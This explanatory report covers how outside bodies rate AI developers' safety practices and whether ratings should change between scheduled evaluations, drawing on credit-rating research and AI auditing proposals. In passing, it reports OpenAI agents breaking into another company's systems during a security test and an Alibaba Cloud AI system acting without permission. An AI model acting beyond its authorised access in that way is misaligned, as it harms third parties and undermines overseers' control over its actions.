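# How to update an assessment of an AI developer's safety practices between scheduled evaluations

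## How AI developers are rated, and why ratings go out of date

A safety rating of an AI developer is a grade or score that an outside body publishes on how well the company handles the risks of its models. The rated companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and most of what outsiders know about their safety work comes from documents the companies choose to release. Raters combine those documents with findings from journalists and independent testers, then summarize them in a rating that a legislator or an investor can compare across companies.

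Evaluators rate AI developers at intervals, typically once or twice a year. Every rating has an evidence cut-off, the date after which new information no longer counts towards it. After that date, safety leaders may leave, managers may merge teams or rewrite policies, and models may cause incidents. Any such event that may affect the rating is an interim event. The published grade does not change when one happens.

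Much of what raters read is safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic's is called a responsible scaling policy, OpenAI's a preparedness framework, and Google DeepMind's a frontier safety framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared 12 frameworks and found that eight contain conditions for halting development and all 12 contain a policy for updating the framework itself. A framework therefore contains both published commitments (public statements of what a developer will or will not do) and a procedure for changing them.

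### The AI Safety Index

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts grade nine companies from A+ to F. The Summer 2026 edition is the fourth from the Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Its staff chose the companies partly by using a leaderboard of model performance from 11 April 2026, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. They then collected evidence on 37 indicators, specific things to check such as whether a company lets outside experts test a model before release. Thirty-five of the indicators come from the previous edition, and the two new ones cover safety incidents and military use.

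The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence is public. The Institute emailed the nine companies a 35-question survey on 20 April to fill gaps, and five answered.

Evidence collection closed on 3 June, and the seven reviewers received the evidence that day. Each graded the domains closest to their own expertise, against absolute standards rather than on a curve. The Future of Life Institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided which mattered most. Staff averaged the reviewers' grades into a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score. The table compares the results with those of the previous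 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Summer 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
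| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI's grade dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03 and crossed the boundary at 2.3, so the lower grade means little. xAI's score fell by 0.52, which is too much for rounding to explain. But xAI also skipped the survey for the first time and was rated on two indicators that did not exist in the winter, so the drop mixes a change at the company with a change in the evidence.

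The averaging also reduces the effect of any single event on the overall grade. Dropping a full letter grade in one domain lowers a company's overall score by a sixth of a point, or 0.17. If an event lowered Anthropic's governance grade by that much, its overall score would fall from 2.66 to 2.49 and it would keep its C+.

Outsiders cannot calculate how a new fact would change a developer's grade, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and the reviewers decide privately how much weight to give each factor. To get an updated grade, outsiders would have to ask the seven reviewers again.

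The Institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It often struggles to tell whether a company has poor practices or poor disclosure. It adds that focusing on practices it can document may lead it to undervalue safety culture. This matters for updates between evaluations because a departure or reorganisation is likely to do much of its damage to safety culture.

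### Ratings of safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, rates only companies' safety frameworks, not their test reports, research papers or anything else. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. One criterion, for instance, is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company is willing to accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths.

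Each criterion gets a score from 0%, if the framework does not mention it, to 100%. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores are low partly because the criteria are aspirational, but a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would reach 51%.

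Stelling and colleagues publish their weights and their reasoning for all 780 scores, so an outsider can rescore a revised framework clause by clause. When a company updated its framework during the assessment, the team rescored the criteria that the update touched. Anthropic released version 3 of its responsible scaling policy in February 2026, after the assessment period had closed, so its score of 34% is for version 2.2, from May 2025.

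The raters acknowledge that their narrow scope gives too high a score to a company with detailed promises and poor follow-through, and too low a score to one with good practices but little documentation. They give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results but then released its Grok 4 model without the usual published account of its testing. They also score whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company earns credit for committing to an outside audit even if the auditor it picks lacks the necessary expertise. The raters disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

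SaferAI's method has also changed. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* presents an earlier SaferAI system with grades out of 5, and the organization's first round of ratings, in 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents. A reader who compares an old SaferAI score with a newer one may mistake a change in method for a change at the company. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024) proposes another way to grade the text of safety frameworks, using seven criteria and 21 indicators, but does not apply it to any company.

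Zach Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch on his own. He listed actions that AI companies could take to avert catastrophe, collected public information on what each company was doing, and converted it into percentage scores. He had some reservations about the percentages, and when he announced a rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he mostly saw it as "a collection of information". In September 2025 he added a notice that he no longer maintained the site, but he left the scores up. Visitors who read the notice can tell that the scores may be out of date, but the scores also circulate without it. Other raters have also continued to use his material. The Future of Life Institute uses his tracking of safety research for its existential safety domain, and its staff had to add the research published after his last update.

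All three raters rely mainly or wholly on public information. Auditors with access to a company's systems could do better, and some have started. AVERI, an auditing organisation, has carried out an audit involving Google DeepMind. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites AVERI's Miles Brundage as saying that AVERI was not paid for the work. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of models from six firms, including Google DeepMind. On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed a voluntary White House accord. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, it includes independent outside assessment of their safety practices. If those assessments take place and the results become public, raters will have firmer evidence than a company's own statements. For now, the accord is another published commitment, signed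 nearly four months after the Index's cut-off.

### How old the evidence is

The evidence for the Summer 2026 Index closed on 3 June, 34 days before the grades came out on 7 July, when Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported them. Some inputs were older, including the company list, which depended on the April leaderboard. DeepSeek's V4 model appeared after the selection cut-off, so it did not affect whether DeepSeek was included. The report's introduction mentions that in June the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its public release, but this happened too late to be included in the reviewers' evidence sheets.

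The grades then stand until the next edition. Earlier editions came out in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. Cumming (2025) announced the December edition in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* on 2 December, 217 days before the summer 2026 grades came out. No fifth edition had appeared by early October 2026, and the Future of Life Institute still listed the summer one among its recent projects. The evidence behind the current grades was 18 weeks old on 7 October. If this edition stands for as long as the December edition did, its evidence will be more than eight months old when the next one replaces it.

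The Future of Life Institute warns readers, in a note on the Index's web page, that the evidence stops at 3 June. The note is the same for all nine companies, so readers learn from it that grades may be out of date but not which ones.

### Text, practice and outcomes

Whether an event between evaluations makes a grade wrong depends on what the grade measures. Raters measure three things. The first is what the company has committed to in its written policy. The second is practice inside the company, such as which tests staff run and who can stop a release. The third is outcomes, meaning how the models behave on safety benchmarks and what harm they do in the world.

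The Index's domains separate published text, company actions and outcomes fairly well. The safety frameworks domain covers published text. For risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute asks reviewers to look at assessments that companies have carried out, "not stated commitments". The current harms domain covers outcomes. The governance domain combines the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy with its record of treating people who speak up. This mixture matters in Meta's case, because its policy scores reasonably but the company has undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

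Two raters can rank the same developers in opposite orders without either being mistaken, because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments in frameworks, where Meta's framework is more specific than Google DeepMind's. Other raters also count research output and published test results.

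Events between evaluations can also be sorted by whether they concern a company's published texts, its practice or its outcomes. When a company rewrites its framework, raters who score texts can rescore it the same afternoon, but people at the company may not work any differently. OpenAI's head of safety left in July 2026, which by itself changed neither OpenAI's framework nor any benchmark result. If the departure changed anything, it changed practice, which outsiders mostly cannot see. In the Hugging Face incident of the same month, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. The incident is an outcome, and it reveals something about practice only once investigators have worked out how it happened.

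SaferAI could ignore a resignation without inconsistency, because its score does not cover who works where. The Future of Life Institute could not do so as easily, because its grades for governance and risk assessment partly describe what people inside the company do.

### What a single event is worth

Assessors can reread a company's documents when the text changes, but they have to infer whether its practice has changed, and it is easy to infer too much from one piece of news. The likelihood ratio helps to limit this. It is the probability of an event if the rating overstates the company's present practice, divided by the probability of the same event if it does not.

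Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain kind of event occurs within the year at 30% of companies whose rating overstates their practice and at 15% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 30/15, or 2. Suppose also that before any news an assessor put the chance that a given company's rating was too generous at 20%. That is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by the ratio:

odds after the event = odds before × likelihood ratio = (1/4) × 2 = 1/2

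Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of one in three, so the probability that the rating is too generous rises from 20% to 33%. Counting companies gives the same answer. Of 100 companies, 20 have ratings that are too generous, and 6 of those experience the event. The other 80 have sound ratings, and 12 of those experience it. So 6 of the 18 companies that experience the event, or one in three, have ratings that are too generous.

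The assessor should be more worried than before, but should still think the rating is probably sound. The size of the change depends heavily on how often the event happens at companies where nothing is wrong. If the rate were 30% in both groups, the ratio would be 1 and the suspicion would stay at 20%, however alarming the headline. A year without the event is weak evidence that the rating is sound. 14 of the 20 companies with a problem and 68 of the 80 without one would have such a year, so it lowers the suspicion only to 17%.

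The arithmetic is easy, but the two rates are hard to find, because nobody publishes them for AI developers as insurers do for drivers. Anyone using the method will have to rely on judgement about how often safety leaders leave well-run companies, or how often a careful developer loosens a policy for good reasons.

An assessor who has published a rating and then receives new information has to decide two things. The first is whether to wait for the next scheduled evaluation or revise the rating as soon as there is a material change, meaning one large enough that the earlier rating may no longer hold. The second is how much weight to give the developer's published commitments compared with its conduct, meaning what the evidence shows it has done. For example, a developer that loses its head of safety will normally still have a framework that makes the same promises the next day.

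## The case for holding a rating until the next scheduled evaluation

The simplest policy is to leave every rating unchanged until the next scheduled evaluation and then weigh all the new evidence at once. The Future of Life Institute follows this policy but does not defend it at length. It says only that it keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow how each company's practices change, and that its staff apply the same search protocols and evidence standards to every company to limit bias. Supporters of waiting can also argue that it is fairer between companies. They can point to credit ratings as well, where agencies deliberately choose stability and economists have measured the drawbacks.

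### One date for every company

People often use ratings to compare companies, and the comparison is only fair if the evidence on each company runs to the same date. In summer 2026, OpenAI scored 0.27 points more than Google DeepMind. If an assessor had read about the Hugging Face incident in July and taken 0.3 points off OpenAI's score, OpenAI would have ranked below Google DeepMind, even though nobody had searched for what Google DeepMind did in July. To check the new order, the assessor would have had to repeat the search for Google DeepMind. Keeping the whole ranking comparable would have meant repeating it for the other companies too, which amounts to a new evaluation.

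Frequent changes would also make trends harder to interpret. Between its winter and summer editions, the Future of Life Institute kept most of its survey questions and most of its panel, adding one new member. So when Meta's score rose, readers had some reason to think Meta had changed. They would have had less reason if staff had also adjusted the score after each news story in between.

Reviewers who see all the evidence together can judge an event in context. One of Alibaba Cloud's AI systems had acted without permission, but the reviewers also saw how the company responded and credited it with having "properly addressed" the incident. OpenAI came first for risk assessment even though it disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after staff had been using a model widely inside the company for some time. Taken alone, that disclosure looks like a reason to mark OpenAI down,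 but no other company had disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use.

A panel that reads months of evidence in one sitting will probably give less weight to any single week. A fixed cut-off doesn't entirely prevent reviewers from giving recent events too much weight, though, because the last weeks before it will be freshest in their minds.

### Companies that attract more attention

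Journalists watch some AI developers more closely than others. If two companies behave identically and each has four damaging events a year, reporters might uncover three at the first company and one at the second. An assessor who takes off 0.1 points for every reported event would then put the companies 0.2 points apart by the end of the year, solely because of press coverage. That difference is most of the real gap between the scores of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

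Revising a rating whenever assessors learn of a failure also puts companies that disclose more at a disadvantage, since publishing a frank incident report gives assessors a reason to lower the company's rating. Companies might respond by publishing less, which would leave assessors with less of the information they depend on.

Scheduled evaluations reduce this bias but don't remove it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that investigative journalism was important in uncovering practices that companies had not disclosed. Its reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret a lack of bad news. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies received an F for governance despite the lack of such reports.

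A scheduled evaluation at least gives each company the same search and the same chance to fill gaps through the survey. The Institute's staff also give reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to help them interpret what Chinese companies publish. An assessor reacting to a headline would be unlikely to do all this. But using the same method for every company can still favour some of them. Mistral complained to Axios that the Index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

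### Why credit rating agencies choose stability

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade companies on how likely they are to repay their debts. Moody's scale has 21 categories, from Aaa down to C. Agencies can change a rating on any day, and share prices give them new information daily, but they rarely change ratings. Cantor and Mann (2006), who worked for Moody's, wrote in *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability* that the agency changed the ratings of 20% to 25% of corporate borrowers each year.

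Their main argument for stability is that people act on ratings in ways that are expensive to undo. Some bond funds have to sell a company's bonds if its rating falls too far. If the agency then restores the rating, the fund may have to pay again to buy them back. Meanwhile, the company may have lost access to credit and shrunk its business.

In 2002, Moody's considered reacting faster to events, but decided to keep its ratings stable after more than 35 meetings with investors, borrowers, regulators and others. Fons, Cantor and Mahoney (2002), in *Understanding Moody's Corporate Bond Ratings And Rating Process*, reported that most people in the market would regard a reversal within, say, three months as evidence of a rating mistake. Moody's later rejected a change to how it handled events such as leveraged buyouts after about 60% of respondents to a consultation opposed it, according to GlobalCapital's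 *Moody's Decides Not To Issue Transitional Ratings*.

Not all investors want stable credit ratings. *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness* (Altman and Rijken, 2005) cites a 1998 survey in which 70% of investors wanted ratings to reflect recent changes in default risk, even if those changes were likely to reverse within a year. Agencies may also have a self-interested motive for keeping ratings stable, because the companies they rate pay them. *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* (Kisgen, Nickerson and colleagues, 2018) found that Moody's was less likely to promote analysts who downgraded companies more often, although it was more likely to promote accurate ones.

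Credit rating agencies say they rate "through the cycle". Altman and Rijken divide this approach into two parts. First, the agency tries to ignore temporary ups and downs and grade only the lasting part of a company's default risk. Second, it changes the rating only when the lasting part has moved a long way, and then only part of the way. From S&P's ratings, they estimated that the lasting part has to move by 1.8 notches to trigger a change, and that a downgrade then covers about 70% of the gap. So S&P would not react if a company's lasting credit quality fell by one notch, but would lower the rating by about 1.4 notches on average if it fell by two. In an earlier paper, *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability* (2004), they concluded that this reluctance to change ratings contributes more to rating stability than the focus on lasting risk does.

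### What stability costs

To measure the downside of waiting, Altman and Rijken compared S&P's ratings of 1,629 companies between 1981 and 2001 with ratings that react immediately. They built a statistical model that used six facts about a company, such as its size and its market value relative to its debts, to predict whether it would default within a year. Every quarter they ranked the companies by the model's predictions and put as many in each grade as S&P had, so the two sets of ratings differed only in which companies got which grade.

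In an average quarter, S&P changed 5.6% of its ratings, while the model changed 39.6%. This stability delayed S&P's rating changes. Its downgrades came 0.56 years after the model's, and its upgrades 0.79 years after. The size of the effect depends on the modelling. *The Impact of the Rating Agencies' Through-the-cycle Methodology on Rating Dynamics* (Altman and Rijken, 2005) estimated that rating through the cycle makes changes 3.5 times rarer, compared with 7.4 times in the other paper.

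Stability also made the ratings less accurate over short periods. Researchers measure this with an accuracy ratio, which is 0% if ratings predict defaults no better than chance and 100% if they perfectly separate future defaulters from everyone else. For defaults within one year, rating through the cycle lowered S&P's ratio by 8 percentage points, while its better information about companies raised it by 2, leaving a net disadvantage of 6 points. The disadvantage disappeared for defaults within three to four years. Over six years, S&P was about 1 point ahead, which is less than the standard error.

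Cantor and Mann made a similar comparison using data from 1999 to 2005 on 2,820 companies, 299 of which defaulted. They used ratings that were derived mainly from share prices and changed 18 times as often as Moody's ratings. The table shows the main results of both studies.

| Measure | Agency ratings | Ratings that react immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings changed in a quarter (Altman and Rijken) | 5.6% | 39.6% |
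| Ratings unchanged after a year (Cantor and Mann) | just over 78% | 13.7% |
| Accuracy ratio over one year (Cantor and Mann) | just over 80% | 84.6% |
| Accuracy ratio over three years (Altman and Rijken) | 73.0% | 73.0% |

Cantor and Mann then tried to make the price-based ratings as stable as Moody's. They changed a rating only when it differed from the latest price-based figure by a minimum number of notches. Matching Moody's stability required a minimum of five notches, and Moody's ratings were then slightly more accurate. They accept that a more sophisticated rule might do better. In some settings, stability may not reduce accuracy at all. Kiff and Kisser (2018), in *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, looked for a trade-off between the two in banks' internal ratings and did not find one.

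### How often early news turns out to be wrong

The case for waiting is strongest if new information often turns out to be misleading. Cantor and Mann counted the companies that had both an upgrade and a downgrade within twelve months, but left the figures out because they showed the same pattern as their other results. Altman and Rijken provide indirect evidence. Their model's upgrades averaged 1.17 notches, of which 0.18 reversed in the next quarter, and its downgrades averaged 1.26 notches, of which 0.12 reversed. So only 10% to 15% of the average change reversed, perhaps because of seasonal patterns in company accounts. S&P's ratings instead fell a further 0.30 notches between the second and eighth quarters after a downgrade, which suggests that S&P had not lowered them enough to begin with.

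Other evidence favours the agencies. *Do Rating Agencies Deserve Some Credit?* compares companies whose share prices fell by the same amount. Agencies were significantly less likely to downgrade a company if the shock behind the fall was temporary, whereas the price of insurance against default showed no such difference. GlobalCapital's *Moody's Rebuffs Criticism It Lags The Market* describes a study by Moody's of cases in which its ratings disagreed with market prices. Moody's found that the gaps tended to narrow within a year, mostly because the market moved towards its ratings.

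But agency analysts look at news when it arrives and decide whether its effects will last. An AI rater who sets all news aside until the next evaluation doesn't make that judgement, so they can't claim the same skill at ignoring false alarms.

### How well the argument fits AI developers

AI developers sometimes reverse their positions quickly. The Index's reviewers noted that OpenAI backtracked on Illinois legislation within a month. An assessor who had changed OpenAI's grade in response to its first position would have had to change it again.

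The Index's scores provide a rough test of waiting. Eight companies appeared in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, and six of their scores moved by less than 0.3 points, or about one grade step (from a C+ to a C, for example). Anthropic's score hardly moved, although the company had weakened its pledge to pause development and one reviewer thought this had damaged safety frameworks across the industry. An assessor who cut Anthropic's overall grade by a full step when it changed the policy in February would have disagreed with the panel in July.

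Waiting worked less well for xAI and DeepSeek, whose scores both fell by more than half a point. The small changes in other developers' scores are also weaker evidence for waiting than they look, because averaging across domains can hide a sharp decline in one.

The Index is not slow compared with credit ratings. If the next edition follows the last one's timetable, an event just after the June cut-off will take about eight months to affect the grades, and an event just before the next cut-off will take about one month. The average delay would be between four and five months, while S&P's downgrades lagged the model's by almost seven.

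However, a delay does more harm when the thing being rated changes faster. Altman and Rijken found that temporary swings in credit quality last about four years, so a seven-month delay covers only a small part of one. AI developers can change much more in seven months. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and the company released a successor to the public. The Index's risk assessment grade describes how a company tested the flagship models it had at the time. Once the company replaces those models, the grade gives little information about how it tested the new ones. If companies release models faster and the Index keeps the same timetable, its grades will be out of date for a larger share of the time they stand.

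Reversing an AI safety rating is also likely to do less harm than reversing a credit rating, because investors don't generally have to sell anything when a safety grade falls, though the rater's reputation still suffers. Altman and Rijken write that, for an agency, "it is better to be late and right, than fast and wrong". Credit agencies can eventually check whether they were right by counting defaults, but AI raters have no comparable record, so nobody can say how much accuracy the Index loses by waiting.

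The credit studies also support ignoring small changes more than waiting until a fixed date. Cantor and Mann tested one rule that changed a rating only when the gap was large and another that required the gap to last several months. At any level of accuracy, the rule based on size produced more stable ratings. An evaluator using this rule would ignore a minor policy edit as long as it stayed minor, but act on a large change immediately.

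Assessors may be able to combine a slow rating with a fast one. Altman and Rijken averaged S&P's ratings with those from a fast-reacting bankruptcy model. In predicting defaults within three years, the combination had an accuracy ratio of 75.9%, compared with 73.0% for S&P alone and 72.6% for the model alone, although each figure has a standard error of 2 points.

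## The case for acting on events as they occur

An assessor can respond to events between evaluations in three ways. They can re-score the company at once and publish the new rating. They can leave the rating unchanged and issue a public notice that they are reconsidering it, called a review notice. Or they can publish the assumptions behind a rating in advance, as validity conditions, and suspend the rating when one fails.

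Re-scoring requires enough evidence to support a new number. A notice requires only a good reason to doubt the old one, but the assessor then has to finish the review and publish the result. Letting a rating lapse takes the most preparation, because the assessor has to decide which facts the rating depends on before knowing which will change.

The basic argument for acting early is that people who look up a rating want to know how the company behaves now. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved xAI from fourth place to seventh. Readers who checked the Index in June 2026 still found xAI in fourth place, two places above Meta, which passed it in July. Some of xAI's fall came from changes in the evidence, but readers saw no sign of a problem in the rankings until July.

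### Re-scoring a company within days

Anthropic published version 2.0 of its responsible scaling policy on 15 October 2024, which *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented as more flexible and nuanced. About a week later, SaferAI cut Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, mainly because it thought Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with vaguer descriptions. Both grades were well below 4, the level above which SaferAI counted risk management as strong, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*.

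The cut was small, but readers saw it quickly. SaferAI released a new set of ratings in July 2025, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. If SaferAI had waited until then to change the grade, readers would have seen the old 2.2 for another nine months.

SaferAI could move this fast because it based its 2024 grades on public documents. It could compare Anthropic's old framework with the new one without needing Anthropic to answer questions.

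Re-scoring one document also takes much less work than a full evaluation. To score 12 companies, Stelling and colleagues reviewed more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions. When a company updated its framework partway through, they only had to re-score the affected criteria and check the other companies' scores for consistency. That check partly answers the objection that re-scoring one company makes the comparison with others unfair.

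Scoring many criteria separately also limits over-reaction. Suppose a company changes one "we will" to "we may consider", and its score on that criterion falls from 50% to 25%. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, its overall score would fall by 25/65, or about 0.4 percentage points. An assessor working from a general impression might deduct far more. Small changes can still alter rankings, however. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, so three such changes by Anthropic would eliminate its lead.

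An assessor who promises to re-score every revision may have to do so often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026. Anthropic took 392 days to replace the first version, but between 24 February and 8 July 2026 it issued five, or one every 34 days on average. It has issued at least five versions since SaferAI gave its score of 34%.

Most of these revisions were minor, and Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with many of them, so an assessor can quickly see what changed. Its list of versions shows no such comparison for the two big rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0, which are the revisions most likely to change a score. Assessors have to make those comparisons themselves.

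Re-scoring works less well for ratings that cover a company's practices. If the head of safety leaves, there may be no new document to score. The Index's reviewers would struggle to set a new governance grade until they knew who had taken over and with what authority. Finding that out could take months, but an assessor can warn readers in the meantime that the old grade is in doubt.

### Marking a rating as under review

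Credit rating agencies have issued such warnings since the early 1990s. Moody's calls its list of ratings under review the Watchlist, and Standard & Poor's calls its own CreditWatch. CreditRiskMonitor's *Moody's Rating Terms* explains that Moody's can put a rating on review for upgrade, for downgrade or, more rarely, with the direction uncertain. Moody's also publishes outlooks, which are milder signals of where a rating is likely to go over the next 18 months or so.

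The most detailed evidence on how these signals perform comes from *The Information Value of Credit Rating Outlooks* (Hamilton, 2006), which uses Moody's records on 7,431 bond issuers from January 1995 to September 2005. Hamilton had also co-written default studies for Moody's.

A review starts when analysts believe a company's credit quality has changed enough that its rating may have to change. A full rating committee makes the decision and announces the likely direction of the rating change. Moody's aims to finish within 90 days, and the reviews in Hamilton's data took about that long on average. It then either changes the rating or confirms it. For some events, such as a planned debt-funded takeover, Moody's also tries to announce how far the rating might fall if the deal goes ahead, a Moody's official told GlobalCapital.

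Hamilton found that 60.9% of reviews for downgrade ended in a downgrade, and 62.6% of reviews for upgrade ended in an upgrade. He also found that 73% of companies on review for downgrade at the start of a month were downgraded within a year. This figure is higher partly because it includes downgrades that came after the review had closed.

So a review notice from Moody's is informative but far from conclusive. If the agency had downgraded each company immediately instead of opening a review, about 39 of every 100 downgrades would have contradicted what its own analysts decided after a closer look.

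Notices also recover some of the accuracy that agencies give up by keeping ratings stable. Hamilton adjusted Moody's published ratings by two notches for a review and one for a positive or negative outlook, so a company on review for downgrade counted as two notches lower. Over five years, this raised the ratings' accuracy ratio from 66.2% to 71.1%. He chose the adjustment after trying many on the same data, so it might help less in future. He also found that the tendency of one downgrade to follow another almost disappeared once he took reviews and outlooks into account, so the notices supplied most of the information about a company's direction that the slow ratings left out.

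Investors had often noticed the trouble before Moody's opened a review. The price of insurance against a company's default typically moved by the equivalent of almost half a rating notch in the 90 days before a review, and by roughly another half notch in the ten days after the announcement. Hamilton cautions that some of the later movement may be a response to the companies' own news, since Moody's sometimes opens a review on the day a company announces a merger.

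Investors couldn't treat the absence of a notice as good news. Moody's often downgraded its riskiest companies without reviewing them first, and companies with only a negative outlook defaulted more often than those on review. Readers of an AI safety rating could also mistake the absence of a notice for good news if an assessor issued notices for some companies but rarely checked on others. The assessor would have to tell readers which companies it monitors and how often.

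Notices are also more useful when they are rare. In Hamilton's data, 7.2% of ratings were on review for downgrade at any one time. In an index of nine companies, the same rate would put less than one company on review on average. AI developers may well deserve more notices than that, but if seven of the nine were permanently under notice, readers would learn little from the notices.

### When a notice is worth issuing

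An assessor can justify a notice on weaker evidence than a new score. In the invented example from earlier, an event with a likelihood ratio of 2 raised the probability that a rating was too generous from 20% to 33%. Lowering the rating at that point would be a mistake two times out of three. Whether to issue a notice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If p is the probability that the rating is too generous, a notice is worthwhile when:

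p × harm from leaving a generous rating unmarked > (1 − p) × harm from marking a sound rating

If there is a 33% chance that the rating is too generous, a notice is justified when leaving such a rating unmarked does more than twice as much harm as a needless notice. Before the event, when the chance was 20%, it would have had to do more than four times as much harm.

A needless notice can harm a company, because customers or investors may avoid it while it is under review, and the harm grows the longer the review lasts. Moody's has a large staff and aims to finish reviews within 90 days, whereas one person ran AI Lab Watch and eventually stopped maintaining it. If an assessor never closes a notice, the company keeps a black mark that nobody has justified. A small organisation should probably issue only notices that it has the staff to resolve, and should publish a deadline with each one.

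The assessor should also publish how its notices turn out. An assessor that issues a notice when it sees a 33% chance of lowering the rating should expect to confirm the rating about twice as often as it lowers it. Readers who assumed the notices were as reliable as those from Moody's would take them too seriously.

### What delay cost Enron's investors

Enron, a US energy company, is a well-known case of rating agencies reacting too slowly. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated its debt investment grade, meaning relatively safe, until 28 November 2001, four days before it filed for bankruptcy. By the time it filed, its share price had fallen below $1 from a peak of about $90 in August 2000.

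The agencies had responded to the news. On 16 October, Enron announced a large quarterly loss, and Moody's put the company's rating on review for downgrade the same day. Moody's lowered the rating by one notch on 29 October and by another on 9 November, which left Enron on the lowest investment grade. On 28 November, Moody's cut the rating by five more notches.

The agencies had reasons to hesitate. A rating below investment grade would have let some lenders demand early repayment and threatened a planned rescue by Dynegy, a rival company. Agency officials later told the US Senate that Enron had withheld information from them. But a fund that was only allowed to hold investment-grade debt could keep Enron's bonds until shortly before the bankruptcy, and its managers could cite the rating as their reason.

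Enron's review notice gave investors who followed the Watchlist 47 days' warning of its bankruptcy, which is an argument for notices. But a notice can't replace a decision, because many people and contracts take account only of the grade. A fixed schedule would have served investors even worse. With eight months between evaluations, Enron's rating might not have changed before it went bankrupt.

A single disaster can't show how often delay does this much damage, and critics naturally choose the agencies' worst failure. The accuracy figures from Hamilton, and from Altman and Rijken before him, are better evidence of the harm slow ratings do in ordinary cases.

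### Letting a rating lapse

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use confidential information to check AI developers' safety claims. They expect that some of an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore want auditors to check each part of a company's work about as often as it changes, and certificates to become invalid when the facts behind them no longer hold.

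| What auditors check | How it changes | When they check it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security | Slowly | In depth, for example once or twice a year |
| Training runs, model releases, incidents | In distinct steps | After each event |
| Live model behaviour, system settings, patterns of use | Constantly | Continuously, with automated tools |

Deep reviews cover things that outsiders can't judge from a single document, such as whether staff feel able to object to a release, so auditors may need to interview staff and read meeting notes. After a release or an incident, auditors check only whether the company applied its safeguards and made a reasonable decision about the risk. Automated tools log changes to a live system and alert auditors when it departs from what they certified. A lead auditor combines this evidence. Auditors should look more often at things that change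 faster, that could do more harm, or that they are less sure about.

The certificate itself works as follows:

1. The auditor lists the conditions on which the certificate rests, such as the model version, its safety settings and the way people get access to it.
2. The auditor also states what would count as a material change to any of them.
3. The company keeps its records up to date and tells the auditor about changes it is planning.
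4. When a material change occurs, the certificate automatically drops to a lower level or carries a warning until the auditor has reviewed the change.

Alternatively, the auditor can give the certificate an expiry date.

If the downgrade is automatic, the auditor doesn't have to decide whether a piece of news is serious while the company and the press are arguing about it. A company that wants its certificate back also has a reason to supply evidence quickly, whereas under a fixed schedule, a company with a good grade benefits from staying quiet about bad news.

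Brundage and colleagues point to precedents. Organisations with information security certificates must maintain their controls continuously and fix weaknesses as conditions change. Aviation companies must apply to amend their approval if a change means they no longer meet its requirements. But AI developers may update their systems far more often than companies in those industries, and a model's behaviour can change gradually or in ways that are hard to notice.

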